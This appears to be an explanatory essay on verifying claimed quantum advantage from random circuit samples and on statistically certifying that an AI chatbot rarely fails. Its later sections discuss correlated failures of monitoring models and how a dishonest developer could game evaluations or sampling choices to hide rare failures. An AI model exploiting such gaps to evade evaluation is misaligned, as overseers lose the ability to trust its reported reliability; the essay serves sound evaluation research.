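A quantum circuit is a sampling program too, but a verifier with an ordinary computer can read it but can't run it. Suppose a company with a quantum computer sends a customer millions of bit strings and claims they are outputs of a circuit the customer chose. The customer knows every gate and has to decide from the strings whether the company ran the circuit.

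In random circuit sampling, the most studied version of this task, the circuit applies layers of randomly chosen gates to n qubits that all start at 0. The device then measures the qubits, which gives a string of n bits. The circuit determines the probability p(x) of every string x, but to compute even one of them, the customer has to sum over exponentially many paths or store the 2^n numbers that describe the qubits' state. For 53 qubits, these numbers take up 72 petabytes at eight bytes each. A prover could certify one probability by sumcheck, but the prover would have to do exponential work.

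The samples themselves are useless. Researchers chose the task because random circuits have no obvious structure for a classical computer to exploit, and because even small, noisy devices can attempt it. When a quantum device completes a task that no classical computer can complete in a reasonable time, they call this quantum advantage or quantum supremacy.

### Too flat to certify

Even if the customer knew every p(x) and had unlimited computing power, it would need a huge number of samples to tell p from every distribution at distance ε or more. Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues (2018), in *Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"*, prove that for nearly all random circuits this number grows at least as fast as 2^(n/4)/ε².

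Their bound implies that, for a fixed ε, the customer needs at least on the order of 1/√p₀ samples, where p₀ is the probability of the most likely string. With 53 qubits, p₀ is typically about 37/2^53, which gives 16 million samples. With 98 qubits, the number is about 70 trillion, and a device producing 5,000 samples per second would take over 400 years to draw them.

The cause is the flatness of the distribution, as in the √N bound for uniformity, not the difficulty of the computation. But the known proofs that even approximate sampling is hard for classical computers rely on the same flatness. Hangleiter and colleagues contrast this with Shor's factoring algorithm. Its quantum part also samples from a very spread-out distribution, but nobody has to certify that distribution, because anyone can check the resulting factors by multiplying them.

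### Linear cross-entropy

Experimenters therefore use a score, the linear cross-entropy, that measures whether the device favours the strings that the circuit makes likely:

score = 2^n × (average of p(x) over the observed strings) − 1

Let z be 2^n·p(x), so that z averages 1 over all strings. In deep random circuits, the share of strings with z above t is about e^(−t). For example, about 37% of strings are more likely than average, and 5% are more than three times as likely.

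A device that outputs uniform noise produces all strings equally often, so the average of z is 1 and the score is 0. An ideal device produces each string with probability proportional to z, so the average of z over its samples is the average of z² over all strings. This is the integral of t²·e^(−t) from zero to infinity, which is 2, so the score is 1. If a fraction F of the runs is free of errors and the rest give uniform noise, the score is F.

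For uniform noise, z has a variance of 1, so the standard error of the score over m samples is about 1/√m. A score of 0.002 is five standard errors above zero if 5/√m = 0.002, which requires 6.25 million samples. This number doesn't depend on n, but the customer has to compute p(x) for every sample, and the time this takes grows exponentially with n.

A high score doesn't prove that the distribution is right. With 53 qubits, a device that always output the most likely string would score about 36.

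### Google's experiment and the classical replies

In 2019 Google AI Quantum and its collaborators first claimed quantum supremacy, in *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor*. Their circuits had 53 qubits, with 1,113 single-qubit gates and 430 two-qubit gates arranged in 20 cycles. From the error rates of the individual parts, they predicted that 0.2% of runs would be error-free. They collected 30 million strings from ten circuits and reported a score of 0.00224 ± 0.00021. The processor took 200 seconds to produce a million strings, and they estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years.

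The score came from running the device on altered circuits, in which some of the gates linking two halves of the chip were missing. By Google's estimate, computing the score for the hardest complete circuits would have taken millions of years. On circuits easy enough to simulate in full, the altered and complete versions had given about the same score.

The 10,000-year estimate was for one algorithm. According to *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019), it simulates the two halves of the circuit separately for each path through the 35 gates that link them. There are about 7 × 10^19 paths, but the algorithm has to follow only 0.2% of them to match the device. Even that would have cost an estimated $3.1 trillion on Google's cloud.

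Tensor-network methods greatly reduced the computation needed by rearranging the sum over paths so that partial sums can be reused. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trace the progress in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*. Soon after Google's announcement, others estimated that the simulation would take two and a half days on a supercomputer. Actual simulations took days on a small cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), then hours, then minutes. Eventually, a classical simulation produced better samples than the quantum processor in less time. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) also reports a simulation that took 304 seconds on 41.9 million cores of a Sunway supercomputer.

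Later experiments used larger circuits. Every row of the table except the last follows *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026). The last row comes from *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026). USTC is the University of Science and Technology of China.

| Experiment | Qubits | Layers | Classical simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
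| Google, 2019 | 53 | 20 | done |
| USTC, 2021 | 56 | 20 | within reach |
| Google, 2024 | up to 70 | up to 32 | none |
| USTC (Zuchongzhi 3.0), 2025 | 83 | 32 | none |
| Quantinuum, 2025 | 56 | 20 | none |
| Quantinuum, 2026 | 98 | 26 | none |
| IBM cloud processor, 2026 | 78 | 40 | none |

The IBM processor, which the public can use over the internet, produced a million strings in 22 seconds. The paper estimates that the classical task would take more than a million years on the supercomputer Frontier, even with unlimited memory. The Google and USTC devices scored around 0.1%, while Quantinuum's trapped-ion devices reached about 10%. Any two qubits in the Quantinuum devices can interact directly, which makes the circuits harder to simulate.

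In December 2026, only the 2019 experiment had been overtaken by classical simulation, yet when Hangleiter informally polled other researchers, fewer than half thought that anyone had achieved quantum advantage. Many remembered the simulation of the first experiment but hadn't followed the later ones.

### From a score to a working device

To conclude from a high score that the device did something no classical computer could, the customer needs four premises:

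1. The reported score is the true score on the hard circuits.
2. The score is close to the fidelity, which measures the overlap between the state that the device prepared and the ideal state. It is 1 if they are the same.
3. The device prepared one particular state, whichever way someone might later choose to measure it.
4. No classical computer could have sampled from a state of that fidelity in a reasonable time.

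The first premise rests on extrapolation, which Hangleiter finds convincing because several methods agree. Experimenters extrapolate from smaller circuits and from easier circuits of the same size. Quantinuum also ran circuits forwards and then backwards to see how often the qubits returned to their starting state. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) objects that quality may fall faster than expected as circuits grow. A dishonest company could also simulate the small circuits classically and present the results as its device's output.

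In July 2026 the philosopher Amit Hagar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued over this premise. In *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, Aaronson wrote that simulating the experiments with about 100 qubits seems hopeless with current methods, but conceded that checking their samples directly seems just as hard as faking them. Hagar replied that the argument is circular, because the evidence that these experiments are beyond classical simulation includes the extrapolated score. His objection affects what the customer can conclude about the device, but not how long the best known algorithms take to simulate a perfect one.

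The second premise depends on the noise. If each of n qubits suffers an error with probability ε in each of d layers, the fidelity falls roughly as e^(−εnd). When ε is below a threshold proportional to 1/n, the score falls at the same rate. Above the threshold, the score falls more slowly, so it can stay high even when the fidelity is close to zero. According to Hangleiter, the 2019 experiment was right at the threshold, while Google's later one was well below it.

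The third premise is needed because, for every state a random circuit produces, another state has about 79% fidelity with it and gives uniformly random strings under the standard measurement. If a company could choose its state after learning how the customer would measure it, it could flip coins and claim 79% fidelity. Most experiments used only one kind of measurement, but Hangleiter argues that another would have worked equally well because it requires only a few extra single-qubit gates, which are very accurate.

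The evidence for the fourth premise is years of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm. In the best simulations, the computation needed falls only in proportion to the target fidelity F, so matching a score of 0.1% takes about a thousandth as much computation as a perfect simulation.

Even if all four premises hold, the samples may be far from the circuit's distribution. The distance between uniform noise and the ideal distribution is 1/e, or 0.368. If the faulty runs of the 2019 device gave uniform noise, the distance between its output distribution and the ideal one was 0.367. The score supports only the much weaker claim that about one run in 500 worked. The score is also an estimate rather than a certificate, because it relies on assumptions about the device.

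### Faking the score

A company that only needs a high score doesn't have to simulate the whole circuit. In *Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking in Shallow Quantum Circuits*, Barak, Chou and Gao (2020) gave the first algorithm designed to get a high score directly. It works for circuits with few layers, but not for Google's circuits.

Gao and colleagues later extended the attack by removing gates to split a circuit into smaller pieces. Suppose a circuit consists of two unconnected halves with 30 qubits each. The value of z for a whole string is the product of the values for its halves. A cheater who samples the first half correctly and flips coins for the second gets an average z of 2 × 1 = 2, and hence a score of 1. But the fidelity is about 2^−30, because the second half is pure noise.

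Real circuits have gates between the pieces, so the score of such an attack falls with the number of layers d, according to Hangleiter as e^(−κd), with κ between 0.4 and 0.5 for circuits like those of Google and USTC. The corresponding rate in the experiments was between 0.2 and 0.4. At 20 layers, the attack would score between about 0.00005 and 0.0003, compared with 0.002 for Google's device. But the attack takes only polynomial time, and a better one might match the device's score.

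Aaronson and Gunn (2019), in *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking*, gave a reason to think that faking the score is hard. They assume that no efficient classical algorithm can estimate the probability that a random circuit outputs all zeros even slightly better than by always guessing 2^(−n). "Slightly better" means reducing the mean squared error by an amount on the order of 2^(−3n). Now suppose a cheater could reliably produce k different strings with a score of s. Someone could use the cheater to estimate this probability:

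1. Pick a random string y and add a NOT gate at the end of the circuit for every qubit where y has a 1. The new circuit outputs y exactly as often as the old one outputs all zeros.
2. Give the new circuit to the cheater, who can't tell which y was chosen.
3. If y is among the cheater's strings, guess (1 + s)/2^n. Otherwise guess 1/2^n.

The string y is on the list with probability k/2^n, and when it is, the guess reduces the mean squared error by at least s²/2^(2n) on average. The overall reduction is therefore at least k·s²/2^(3n), which contradicts the assumption once k is about 1/s², or 250,000 strings for a score of 0.002.

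The assumption turned out to be too strong. Qiu and colleagues note that conjectures of this kind fail for shallow circuits, so the argument doesn't rule out spoofing there. *Classically Spoofing System Linear Cross Entropy Score Benchmarking* (2024) shows that a related score, which others had proposed as a more robust replacement, can also be faked when the experiment is very noisy. Hangleiter relies on a different conjecture, that efficient attacks can't reduce κ below some fixed positive rate. Devices with low enough noise would then beat every efficient attack.

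### Do the hardness estimates survive?

One argument that random circuit sampling is hard used the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a stronger version of the hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. With an untrusted prover's help, the protocols for set sizes would turn a fast classical sampler for noisy circuits into a fast way to estimate output probabilities. SETH ruled that out for some circuits. Aaronson and Gunn state the result as a classical sampling time of about s·2^n steps for these circuits, where s is the score.

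That bound is no longer justified, but it was never strong enough to support the 2019 claim. For 53 qubits and a score of 0.002, it is only about 2 × 10^13 steps, which a desktop computer can do in hours. For 98 qubits and a score of 0.1, it would be about 3 × 10^28 steps, which would take about a thousand years at 10^18 steps per second.

*How many qubits are needed for quantum computational supremacy?* used similar conjectures about other counting problems to estimate, for instance, that 98 photons would be enough for an experiment with light. The refutation of SETH doesn't automatically disprove those conjectures, but it makes them less plausible by analogy.

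The new counting algorithms don't change Google's estimate of 10,000 years or the later estimates, because those are based on the running times of known algorithms, which the new ones don't improve on in practice. Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage*, show how to turn a circuit into counting problems whose number of variables is proportional to the number of qubits plus the number of gates. Google's 2019 circuits have 53 qubits but 1,543 gates. Simulating n qubits by storing the full state takes time proportional to 2^n times the number of gates, so the counting method is faster for large n only if the number of gates grows more slowly than n√log n.

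This condition allows only circuits with fewer than about √log n layers, whereas the theoretical evidence that random circuits are hard to sample applies to circuits with about log n layers or more. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, nobody can sample exactly from every quantum circuit in polynomial time, and this theorem also doesn't use either hypothesis.

### Random bits against the clock

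Suppose a lottery operator wants random bits from a company it doesn't trust. A dishonest company might send the output of a pseudorandom generator, which looks random but which the company can predict. Limiting the company's time is one way to make the score more useful.

The operator sends a fresh random circuit and demands a string within a few seconds. It repeats this many times, then uses a supercomputer to compute the score for a random selection of the circuits. If simulating a circuit takes an hour, the company can't simulate one in time to answer, but the operator can check 300 answers in under two weeks. A high score then indicates that the strings came from quantum measurements, whose results nobody can predict. A randomness extractor can turn the strings into nearly uniform bits.

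In 2025 Minzhao Liu and colleagues did this over the internet with Quantinuum's 56-qubit computer. They used several supercomputers to check the answers and certified 71,313 bits of entropy against a restricted class of attacks.

Checking a string takes as much computation as simulating the circuit, so the protocol works only for circuits that can be simulated in hours but not in seconds. A company with unexpectedly fast hardware or a better algorithm could cheat. The security proof for the original proposal also needs a conjecture that *On Certified Randomness from Fourier Sampling or Random Circuit Sampling* (2021) calls strong and nonstandard, which is that the output of random circuits looks uniform even to quantum versions of AM with exponentially many samples. According to *Phase transition in Random Circuit Sampling* (2023), Google's study of the protocol, the amount of randomness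 per circuit should grow with the number of samples times the fidelity, so a low fidelity means little certified randomness. The original proposal had the amount growing with the number of qubits.

### Circuits with a hidden answer

The customer could avoid the computationally demanding check by using a peaked circuit, which looks random but outputs one string, known only to the customer, far more often than any other. Suppose this string has a probability of 10% and the device has a fidelity of 50%. The string then appears in about 5% of runs, so the customer will see it at least once in 90 runs with probability 99%. A cheater who can't find the peak would have to guess one string out of 2^n.

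Hiding the peak well is difficult. *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (2025) presented large peaked circuits that a quantum computer could solve much faster than the classical methods tested, without claiming a proof of hardness. Six months later, *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits* (2026) solved them classically. Each circuit was roughly a computation followed by its disguised reversal, and the attack exploited this structure. The second paper suggests building circuits whose peak is the solution to a hard problem, as in Shor's algorithm, instead of disguising a shortcut.

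*Complexity and hardness of random peaked circuits* (2025) studies circuits without such an obvious mirror structure. They are harder to generate because numerical search works only at sizes a classical computer can simulate. The paper proposes stitching smaller circuits together to reach larger sizes.

Earlier, Shepherd and Bremner hid a bias in circuits whose quantum gates can be applied in any order. The customer could detect the bias in a few samples, but others found ways to work out the secret from the circuit. Hangleiter describes two newer designs. In one, a hidden structure lets the customer compute the score faster than a cheater can simulate the circuit, though still in exponential time. The other uses a hidden error-correcting code to make checking efficient, but its security depends on assumptions that few people have tested.

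### Circuits with built-in checks

On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced an experiment that checks itself as it runs. Most of its gates are Clifford gates, a limited set that classical computers can simulate efficiently. Extra qubits detect errors, and the experimenters keep only the runs with no detected errors. They measure a lower bound on the fidelity using a version with only Clifford gates, then insert T gates, which make simulation hard, in places where they don't disturb the checks. The bound still applies to the harder circuit.

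According to Qiu and colleagues, the announced circuit had 70 data qubits, 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates. Others soon computed the exact probabilities of all its samples by exploiting the arrangement of the qubits in a line. The experimenters then arranged 64 qubits in a ring and used 314 T gates. In November 2026, Qiu and colleagues sampled this circuit and an older one with 70 qubits and no T gates on eight GPUs:

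| | Quantum device | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits: score | 0.47 | 1.03 |
| 70 qubits: time | 1,950 s | 1,265 s |
| 64 qubits: guaranteed fidelity | 0.349 | 0.908 |
| 64 qubits: time | 870 s | 864 s |

The two halves of the 70-qubit circuit are so strongly entangled that 35 of the output bits are uniformly random. Qiu and colleagues drew these bits at random and computed the resulting state of the other 35 qubits, which only 2^35 numbers are needed to describe. For the 64-qubit circuit, they chose 64 of their 1,389 samples in advance and repeated the calculations behind them more precisely to obtain the guaranteed fidelity.

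Qiu and colleagues trace the weakness of the 64-qubit circuit to the checks. A T gate can go only where the checks would miss a certain kind of error, and good checks leave few such places early in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of 73 layers, and T gates near the end do little to make the circuit harder to simulate. They don't consider this conflict between good checks and hardness of simulation unavoidable, and they have found circuits that avoid simple versions of it.

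Built-in checks protect against faults, but not against a dishonest company. Hangleiter points out that it is very easy to invent strings that pass them, so the customer has to trust that the company made the measurements. The device can instead estimate an average quantity rather than produce samples, as in a recent Google experiment. Aaronson notes that a second quantum computer can check such an estimate by repeating it. Cryptographic protocols allow a customer with only a classical computer to verify general quantum computations without trusting the device, but they need far larger and more accurate quantum computers than today's.

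## The claim that an AI model rarely fails

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to online shops and claims that it reveals one buyer's address to another in fewer than one conversation in a million. Unlike a single output of a large quantum circuit, a single conversation is easy to check, because anyone who knows which address belongs to which buyer can spot a leak. But the claim covers far more conversations than anyone can test, and the few that go wrong may have nothing obvious in common.

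### What a clean test record proves

Let p be the probability that the chatbot fails in a random conversation. If a customer tests n independent random conversations, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). When p is 3/n, this is just under 5%. So if the customer accepts the claim "p is below 3/n" only after seeing no failures in n conversations, they will accept it at most 5% of the time if it is false. To verify with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, the customer needs three million conversations without a failure, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence.

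Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.8 trillion trials for a margin of one in a million. But the shortcut works only if there are no failures. A customer who wants to be able to accept the claim after one failure has to plan for 4.7 million trials.

The 5% is how often the test misleads people, not how likely this chatbot is to fail. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates what someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate should expect after it runs for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has only a 50% chance of running for as long again. By the same formula, a chatbot that has passed three million trials without a failure has about a 0.3% chance of getting through its next billion conversations without one.

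### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into this limit long before chatbots existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that may fail with probability at most 10^−9 in a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this requirement would run for ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

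Developers usually repair a program after each failure, which lowers its failure rate. In one experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend and found that the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress in making software more reliable slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them helps less. In data from a command and control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio was 70. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures can rule that out. The same problem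 arises when a company retrains a chatbot after each failure, because the old version's failure-free trials may not apply to the new one.

Adding a second program to catch the first one's mistakes helps less if both tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose a chatbot and a monitoring model each fail on one conversation in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one in a million. But if all the failures occur in the hardest 1% of conversations, where each model independently fails 10% of the time, both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments with separately written programs found that redundancy improved reliability much less than it would have if failures were independent.

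For self-driving cars, the event to avoid is a fatal crash. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculates that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires observing about 96 deaths.

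In September 2026 Waymo (2026), which runs a self-driving taxi service, reported 270 million autonomous miles. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies only if there were no deaths and software changes didn't make the cars less safe. Injuries are common enough to measure sooner. Waymo's own comparison with human drivers showed 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, a difference of 87 crashes. A company can collect so many miles only by putting its cars into service, so it gets most of the evidence after deciding to deploy them.

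### Starting from other evidence

Tests can support a stronger claim when there are other reasons to trust a system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines road tests with knowledge from design and verification, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The user states only the beliefs they can justify, and the method makes pessimistic assumptions about everything else.

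Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system never fails, and they want to be 95% sure that its failure rate is at most one in a million. The most pessimistic way to assign the other 10% is to put all of it on a rate just above one in a million, since that is the hardest violation to detect. The engineers then need 750,000 clean trials. If they start out only 50% sure that the system never fails, they need 2.94 million, which is almost as many as they would need with testing alone.

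The main difficulty is justifying the initial 90%. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose method has always produced sufficiently reliable software. After n successes in n projects, someone with no other information should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten projects, that is 11/12. Strong confidence in an AI model is even harder to justify, because the model's behaviour comes from training rather than from a design that engineers can check line by line. A conclusion that depends on such a belief is also an estimate, because a customer who doesn't share the belief has no reason to accept the conclusion.

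### Whether the company can help

The company knows its chatbot much better than the customer does, so its help might be expected to replace most of the three million trials. If the customer can only query the chatbot, it can't. This follows from the simulation argument that rules out cheap proofs of uniformity:

1. Let M be a chatbot that never fails, and suppose the customer always accepts it if the company follows the protocol.
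2. Let M′ be a copy that fails on a hidden set of conversations. Each conversation belongs to the set with probability ε, independently of the others.
3. A dishonest company sells M′ but sends exactly the messages that an honest company would send about M.
4. The customer can notice a difference only by querying a conversation in the hidden set. With q queries, it misses the set with probability at least (1 − ε)^q.

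To get this probability below 5%, the customer needs about 3/ε queries, exactly as many as without the company's help. Even if the customer may be wrong a third of the time, whether the claim is true or false, it still needs about 0.4/ε queries.

This is derived from the standard argument and is not a published theorem about models that never fail. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) uses the same kind of argument to prove a closely related bound. Checking a claimed failure rate of about one half to within a margin g takes at least on the order of 1/g queries.

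The company's help is valuable when failures are common, because testing alone takes on the order of 1/g² queries. Suppose the company claims that experts would rate 10% of the chatbot's answers unhelpful, and the customer wants to reject the claim if the true share differs by more than one percentage point. The customer sends the company about 295,000 randomly drawn questions, and the company has experts rate all the answers. The customer checks that about 10% of the answers were rated unhelpful, then has its own experts rate about 1,200 randomly chosen answers. If the claim is false, the company must have given false ratings for at least 0.25% of the answers, and the customer's experts will probably find one. The total probability of error is at most 10%.

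The customer still has to collect 295,000 real questions, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid the 1/g² growth in this number. But if a public program generates the questions, the customer needs to generate only the ones it checks. The company can do its part once for many customers by deriving the questions from a lottery draw held after it has fixed the model.

None of this reduces the work of checking for rare failures. A clean record needs only on the order of 1/g trials, and the protocol requires about as many queries. Human judgment also becomes a problem. Couteau and colleagues allow the two parties to rate answers differently, but their protocols work only if the average disagreement is less than half the margin. For a margin of one in a million, the parties would have to disagree on fewer than one answer in two million.

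### What a critic can prove

Showing that the chatbot does fail is much easier. One bad conversation refutes the claim that it never fails, and the customer can confirm that conversation with a single query. To show that failures are common, a critic can use the hashing protocol for proving that a set is large, as long as the customer knows the distribution of the inputs.

Suppose a public program turns 100 random bits into a test conversation, and the same bits fix the chatbot's random choices. The critic claims that the chatbot fails on at least 2^80 of the 2^100 possible strings, or about one in a million. The customer should reject this claim if the true number is at most half as large. The hashes here have 81 bits, and the critic answers each challenge with a string on which the chatbot fails. As before, 590 challenges reduce the error to 1%, so the customer runs the chatbot at most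 590 times. Distinguishing the two failure rates by random testing would take more than 60 million runs.

The critic's work is also feasible. If the hash function consists of parities, each challenge amounts to 81 linear equations in 100 unknown bits, which have about 2^19 solutions. The critic can list these and run the chatbot on each, which takes about 310 million runs for all 590 challenges.

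The company can't use the protocol to prove that failures are rare. The matching protocol for upper bounds needs a random failing conversation that the customer knows and the company doesn't, and a customer who tested a chatbot that rarely fails would seldom have one. The protocol for large sets also stops working if the customer has only a sample of real conversations, because the critic could then point to failures that hardly ever occur in practice.

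The customer could learn more from a critic who was certain to find and report any failure, because the critic's silence would then be evidence that there were none. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies a learner who questions two competing provers, only one of whom is honest. The simulation argument doesn't apply there, because the honest prover would expose the false claims about M′. In practice, a critic who can only query the chatbot needs about a million conversations to find a failure that occurs once in a million, and the customer can't tell whether a silent critic has searched enough.

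### Counting failures from the weights

The simulation argument also stops working if the customer has the chatbot's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, because the customer can then tell M and M′ apart. In principle, the parties can then write the chatbot, the conversation generator and a test for failure as one circuit, and use sumcheck to certify the number of failing strings.

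The prover has to do the heavy computation. Counting by brute force over 100 random bits would take 2^100 runs of the chatbot, which is impossible. For a family of conversations that differ in 40 yes-or-no choices, it takes 2^40 runs, or about 1.1 trillion. If each run takes 10^12 operations, a computer that performs 10^18 per second needs about 13 days, not including the work of producing the proof. The result would cover every conversation in the family but none outside it. Solvers have certified approximate counts for networks whose neurons each output a single bit, but those networks are much simpler than a chatbot.

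A prover could save work by explaining how a network computes its answers, instead of trying every input. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes work by Gross and colleagues that uses the internal structure of models to prove guarantees about their performance. These guarantees are stronger than those from queries, but in 2024 the approach did not scale to the larger models studied in that paper.

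### Estimating what never happened in the tests

If nobody can count the failures, the next best option is to estimate their probability, even when it is too small to measure by random testing. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, calls this problem low-probability estimation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, its 2024 paper, is about estimating how often a small language model ranks a chosen token first when its input comes from a specified distribution. If that probability is far below 1/n, a tester who tries n random inputs will nearly always see no such outputs, and so can't distinguish 10^−10 from 10^−20.

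The paper compares two kinds of methods. One is importance sampling, which finds inputs that lead to the rare output, samples them more often than they normally occur, and corrects the estimate for this. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 mentions a gift card, and the chatbot fails in 10% of those and in no others, so its failure rate is one in a million. A tester can draw 1,000 conversations, half of which mention a gift card, and count each failure as 1/50,000 of a failure. About 50 failures then add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 conversations gives one in a million.

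This works because the tester guessed that gift cards were a problem. If the chatbot also fails in one in 10,000 conversations for some unrelated reason, the other 500 draws have a 95% chance of missing those failures, which would make the estimate about a hundred times too low. A dishonest company that chose the sampling method could make sure the estimate was too low.

The other method, activation extrapolation, fits a simple distribution to the model's internal values and uses it to estimate the probability of an extreme result. Suppose the chatbot fails when some value rises five standard deviations above its average. If the value follows a normal distribution, this happens in about three of every ten million conversations. If it follows a logistic distribution, which has a similar bell shape but heavier tails, it happens in about one of every 8,700. In the paper's experiments, both kinds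 of methods did better than random testing, and importance sampling did best.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9 by splitting a rare event into a series of less rare steps. In a simplified version, a tester draws 1,000 inputs and keeps the 100 that give the target token the highest scores. The tester then makes variations of these inputs that still score above the cutoff, and again keeps the highest-scoring tenth. If the model outputs the target token after six such steps, the token's probability is about 0.1^6, or one in a million, and the tester has run the model thousands of times instead of millions.

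The paper also proposes scoring rules for such methods. A method that always answered "zero" would be off by at most 10^−5 in this range but would be useless, so the rules account for differences in order of magnitude between these probabilities. A tester gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so a question that produced no failure in testing may still have a small chance of producing one. Anthropic's *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these chances, called elicitation probabilities, to forecast behaviour that never appeared in the tests. Suppose one question in 10 has an elicitation probability above 10^−8, one in 100 above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 above 10^−4. If the pattern continues, one question in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%,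 though the tests included no such question.

The paper fits a curve to the highest elicitation probabilities in the test set to predict the highest probabilities among many more questions. In experiments, this method could forecast how often questions would exceed a threshold that no test question had reached. The result depends on the assumed shape of the tail. With a log-normal distribution instead, moderate errors in the extreme values led to severe underestimates of how often the behaviour would occur.

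*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If one question in 10,000 has a dangerously high risk, the chance of at least one such question among 10,000 is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or 63%.

Such forecasts can warn a company about a problem before launch, but they can't certify that there is none. Suppose the chatbot fails only for buyers from one small village, and conversations with everyone else contain no near misses. Its test data then look the same as data from a chatbot that never fails, so any curve fitted to them gives the same forecast. To certify a low failure rate from queries alone, the customer still needs about three million trials.

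### What a proven benchmark score certifies

Companies often support claims about a model with its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. A cryptographic proof can show that the score is genuine without revealing the model's weights. The company publishes a short digest that commits it to the weights. It then proves that a model with this digest answered the benchmark questions and that a specified grading program scored those answers at, say, 9,970 out of 10,000. As in any argument system, the proof is convincing only if the company can't break the underlying cryptography.

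The proof certifies the score of this model on these inputs. It doesn't certify that the company kept the questions out of the training data, that the grading program detects every failure, or that the company serves its customers the same model. Couteau and colleagues point out that a company can influence an evaluation through its choice of training data, test data, metrics and settings, even if it computes everything correctly.

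A proven score can support a claim about the failure rate if the test inputs are random and the company couldn't predict them. Suppose the company publishes the digest, a lottery draw then determines three million random conversations, and the company proves that the chatbot failed in none of them. The customer can then conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, without running the chatbot. This doesn't contradict the simulation argument, because the proof is about the committed weights, which differ between M and M′. The company still has to run all three million conversations, and producing the cryptographic proof takes much more computation than running them.

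### Models that prove each answer

A user can't tell from a failure rate, even a certified one, whether a particular answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to prove each answer to a fixed verifier, a program that sends the model queries and then accepts or rejects the answer. The verifier must be sound for every input, meaning that no prover can make it accept a wrong answer except with small probability.

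For example, if a model states that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, it can prove this by adding that 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 1 × 84, so none can be larger than 6. A model that wrongly answered 3 couldn't complete the proof, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is divisible by 6.

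With such a verifier, the model's error rate no longer determines how often a user accepts a wrong answer. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 2^−40, the chance that it accepts any wrong answer in a million attempts is below one in a million. This holds even if the questions change or someone chooses them to confuse the model. A bad model fails to prove its answers, so the user notices that it is unreliable. The user still has to test the model to learn how often it will succeed on future questions.

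The method requires a precise definition of a correct answer and a verifier that can check it efficiently. Both exist for some mathematical questions, but nobody has such a verifier for questions like whether medical advice is safe for a particular patient. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers people as verifiers and notes that they make mistakes, while the classical theory assumes that every check is exact. *Neural Interactive Proofs* trains the verifier instead of writing it by hand, which could extend the idea to tasks without a known checking procedure. But a trained verifier may also fail, and the customer would then need to know how often.

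### When use differs from testing

A failure rate measured in tests applies to the distribution of the test inputs. If real conversations are at total variation distance d from the test conversations, the real failure rate can be higher by as much as d. To certify a rate of one failure in a million, the customer would need to know that the two distributions differ by less than one part in a million. It is more useful to have a limit on how much more likely any conversation is in real use than in the tests. If none is more than ten times as likely, the real failure rate is at most ten times the tested rate, and 30 million trials without a failure are enough to certify one in a million.

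Such a limit is hard to justify for a new product, and it doesn't hold when users try to cause failures. An attacker who knows a phrase that appears in one test conversation in a billion can use it in every conversation. Couteau and colleagues warn similarly about generated test data, because their protocols don't check that the data resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

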